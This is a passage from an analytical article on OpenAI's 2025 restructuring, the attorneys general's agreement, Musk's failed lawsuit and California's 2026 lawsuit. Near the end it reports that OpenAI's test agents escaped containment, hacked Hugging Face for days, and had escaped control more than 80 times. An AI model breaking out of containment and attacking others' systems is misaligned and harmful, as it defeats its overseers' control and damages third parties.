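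| OpenAI diverted charitable assets | In 2019 the nonprofit received a capped equity stake at fair value, based on an independent valuation, and has always held it for charitable purposes |
| The 1990s health conversions are a precedent | The nonprofit is not converting, and those cases relied on statutes about health facilities |
| Private profits violate the nonprofit's tax-exempt status | A charity may control a business that also benefits investors and staff, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser |
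| Musk's bid sets a minimum value | The bid was not genuine, and the nonprofit is not giving up control |
| The assets should go to independent charities | OpenAI has broken no law, so there is nothing to remedy |

OpenAI wrote that it was "just not true" that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. This denial was correct by 15 May, but the petitioners had accurately described the plan OpenAI was still pursuing when they filed.

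OpenAI's answer about 2019 was more substantial. If the nonprofit received a fair price for its research and staff, it had exchanged its assets, not lost them. But OpenAI didn't disclose the valuation, so outsiders couldn't check whether the price was fair. The petitioners had also argued that California law required the nonprofit to report the transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI said it had done so, and cited a filing from November 2020, about 20 months after it announced the capped-profit company.

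OpenAI was right that the health statute did not cover an AI company. But the petitioners also relied on the attorney general's power to enforce charitable trusts, which isn't limited to health care.

OpenAI's weakest argument was that the petitioners wanted a valuation based on a change of control that would not happen. In the same letter, OpenAI confirmed that the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests for shares in the PBC. Whether or not it kept control, the nonprofit was giving up its right to the profits above the caps and needed to receive a fair price for it.

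AB 501, a bill by California Assemblymember Diane Papan, would have barred a charity like OpenAI's from restructuring into a for-profit business. In April 2025 Papan replaced its text with provisions about aircraft liens, and the decision on OpenAI's restructuring stayed with the attorneys general.

### Why Musk could sue

The petitioners could only ask Bonta to act, but Musk could sue because he had given the nonprofit about $38 million. He argued that he gave the money for a specific purpose, which created a charitable trust that he could enforce as the donor. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the money came without restrictions, so no trust existed. They also argued that Musk had lost any standing by giving through intermediaries. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and sent the case to trial.

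Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching the trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the for-profit structure, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit rather than to him. These remedies went further than those in *Not for Private Gain*, and his company xAI would have gained from them.

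### The subpoenas to other critics

In 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from several of its other critics, including Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation. In October, Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill on AI safety and transparency, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters.

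Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked The Midas Project to list every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public it had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the requests. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their organizations.

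OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a party to the case was paying for outside support, particularly from a group that had filed a brief, but that doesn't explain a request for messages about SB 53 or for a small watchdog's press contacts. Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and former employees may hesitate to talk to someone whose messages OpenAI has demanded.

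### The trial and the verdict

The three-week trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Molo questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early days, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after it had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

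The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, and the limit for a breach of charitable trust is three years. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm behind that claim had occurred before 5 August 2021, and the other two claims had later cut-off dates. Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017, and OpenAI had publicly announced the capped-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that deal ended the profit caps, although OpenAI did not formally replace them until the 2025 restructuring.

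On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The verdict came an hour into the testimony of Musk's damages expert, who had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, The Decoder (2026) reported. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." That is true of the timing, because the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged breach. But no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it. The verdict also doesn't prevent the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, from raising similar questions.

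Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings that the evidence supports, and the judge had said there was "a substantial amount" of evidence for this one. Even if Musk won the appeal, the case would most likely return to the trial court, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

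## The October 2025 agreement and the challengers' verdicts

In late October 2025, Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised plan, and OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether the plan served the charity's purpose.

Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published any plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, she and Bonta told OpenAI's board that the deaths were "unacceptable". They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, according to Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

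The two states' terms largely match. California's are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October. Bonta promised not to object provided that what OpenAI told his office was accurate, including its statement that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute over it.

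### Control of the board and of safety decisions

The agreement confirms the powers that OpenAI's lawyers had described to Bonta in May. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, and the company can't be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's approval. These rights come with a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the nonprofit keeps those shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other shares that can vote on directors.

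The nonprofit can remove the PBC's directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders. Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin pointed this out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), after reading the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit would need allies to block such a vote, but it would still choose the replacement.

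On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. This closes much of the gap that the same group had found in the May plan. For example, directors deciding whether to release a risky model may no longer weigh the danger against the contract it would win. On everything else, they balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and the group regretted that this includes lobbying. The memorandum doesn't define safety and security issues, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does, so the rule's effect depends largely on how OpenAI classifies a decision.

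The committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend the PBC board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. In October 2025 the other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both the nonprofit and PBC boards. A board resolution from September 2024 describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the group made its assessment.

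Jennings announced that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, but Bonta's memorandum commits the PBC only to "publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the PBC will use. Hedley and the others counted the stop-and-assist commitment as saved, but said it would legally bind the PBC only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI had not done.

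The PBC must also publish an account of its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own rights. He can hire experts to study the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives him three weeks to decide whether to go to court, but none of these terms gives him a veto.

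### What the nonprofit received and gave up

The nonprofit received its 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant in place of its old claim on profits. The warrant gives it the right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The table shortens the group's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
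|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Manages the business | None | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt releases |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, through the nonprofit | None | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
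| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

Whether 26% was fair compensation depends on how well OpenAI does. If OpenAI stayed at its October 2025 value of $500 billion and no investor had reached a cap, the old 2% would be worth about $10 billion, so the nonprofit would be far better off under the new terms. It would be far worse off if OpenAI became extremely valuable. Obsolete cites a scenario, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas its 26% would come to about $8 trillion, before any dilution or extra shares from the warrant.

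Microsoft may already have gained from the change. It received a 27% stake worth $135 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If the press reports of a $92 billion cap were right and complete, that stake was worth $43 billion more on the first day than the most Microsoft could have received under the old terms.

Outsiders could not tell whether the nonprofit's stake and warrant together matched what it gave up, because OpenAI had not disclosed the profit caps then in force or the number of shares the warrant would bring. Hedley and the others thought this unlikely. They also worried about the warrant's deadline, because a nonprofit that gains from a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years has a reason to prefer speed, and its own committee decides whether to delay a model.

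The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's earlier rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI was free not to commercialize it. The new deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032. The group called this "a poignant loss" but accepted that such a right would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing.

### Why the verdicts differ

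Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but "still inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. Almost any outcome would have looked good compared with the December plan. In November, Whitmer said the result was in some sense a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI was supposed to be in 2015. Markov, the former employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected.

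Chan Loui had welcomed the May reversal but wanted details showing how the nonprofit would actually be in control, and the agreement supplies several. She and Horwitz had also said that if the nonprofit gave up its role as parent, most of its directors should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. The agreement falls short of that test. Bonta required most of the PBC's directors to be independent but let the PBC's board decide who counts as independent. Obsolete found grounds to doubt the independence of four of the board's eight members: Altman, who is an employee, and three directors whose businesses were OpenAI customers or stood to gain from its work.

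EyesOnOpenAI judged the deal against the health-insurance conversions of the 1990s, which created foundations separate from the companies that funded them. The agreement failed by that standard because the same people would run both the charity and the company. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Aguilar said in the same report that the nonprofit was still under the influence of the business it was meant to oversee.

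The coalition also doubted that the money would reach the public. Despite its new name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that most large foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year. With $130 billion in assets, it would otherwise have to pay out $6.5 billion a year. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, came to $40.5 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). But most of its wealth is in shares, not cash. It has pledged $25 billion for health and for technical work on making society resilient to AI, but hasn't said when it will spend the money. PICO California, a member of the coalition, accepted $450,000 from the December round and said it would keep campaigning.

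Public Citizen's Weissman saw no sign that the nonprofit had controlled the business in the two years since Altman's return in November 2023, so he thought that letting it keep formal control only preserved the problem. Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* repeated his call to dissolve the nonprofit, and said new charities should receive its controlling interest as well as its shares. In September, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had proposed, as a fallback, that if the attorneys general allowed the plan, the payment for the lost caps should go to independent charities.

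Weissman also made an argument that the other challengers had mostly not raised. He argued that if the nonprofit follows management's lead, its quarter of the shares and its power to choose every director protect management from ordinary shareholders as well, so the company would answer to neither the public nor its investors. The two-thirds removal vote weakens this objection a little, but the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

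Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and said the nonprofit now had a direct route to major resources before AGI arrives. The second claim has some merit, because the right to profits above the caps might have paid nothing for years. Jennings described the talks as long and intensive and said the terms reinforced the guardrails around OpenAI's technology. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed the agreement as "a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), although Jennings's review had by then lasted more than a year.

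Hardly anyone disputed which powers the nonprofit had on paper. Weissman expected it never to use them, while Hedley's group thought it might, and published five signs to watch for over the next year:

- directors who take their divided loyalties seriously
- a new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise
- a qualified chief executive for the nonprofit who is independent of the PBC, which ruled out Altman
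- staff and outside experts for the Safety and Security Committee
- better disclosure to the public

### The first year

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board but not the PBC's. The appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director seven weeks before the deadline. It also closely fits the group's second sign, since they had asked for someone who understood the decisions the nonprofit could now veto.

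The *OpenAI Report Card*, published for the agreement's first anniversary in October 2026, was less favorable. It is evidently by EyesOnOpenAI, because it cites the coalition's May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own. It said that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and raised the suspicion that Christiano's appointment was a public-relations move during an uproar over safety. It correctly counted nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors as also sitting on the PBC's board, including two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July. If the nonprofit ever votes on removing a PBC director, most of the voters will be that director's colleagues on the PBC board.

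The coalition's main example of divided loyalty is Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the company, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes, according to evidence from Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI had listed D'Angelo as an independent director. Whether the contract is bad for the nonprofit depends on its price and who approved it, not on the stakes alone. A conflict-of-interest policy is meant to govern both, and OpenAI had promised Bonta a robust one.

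By May, the trial evidence had led the coalition to ask Bonta to reopen the matter. Its letter requested an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the board could oversee those assets independently. Aguilar said in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that OpenAI might have withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. If Bonta found that it had, the consequences could be serious, because his promise not to object depends on those facts.

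A stock-market listing might settle part of the argument about price, since a public prospectus would normally have to describe the warrant. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed for a listing, but confidentially.

The Report Card is harsher and less careful on safety. It says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such requirement. The memorandum obliges the PBC to supply staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably requests, and leaves it to the nonprofit to ask. The Report Card also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. By its own account, however, those closures took place over roughly two years, and OpenAI closed the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024.

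Their strongest evidence is an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, could not have prevented this because OpenAI had not released the models. But its authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could have demanded stronger containment beforehand. Judging the committee fairly would require knowing whether it had been told about the tests and what it asked for. OpenAI responded to the attack by urging California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

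### California's lawsuit

In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack on Hugging Face as two and a half days of hacking by hundreds of coordinated agents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

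Bonta also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled his subpoenas, answering with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the regular meetings OpenAI promised in 2025 had not given his office the information it needed.

Bonta brought the lawsuit under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than on the challengers' legal theory. He could use those laws against an AI company that had never been a charity. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, he accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and does not mention the 2025 agreement or the directors' duty to the mission. He gave up none of his other claims by signing the memorandum, so he can still accuse OpenAI of breaking it, and would do so in the same San Francisco court.
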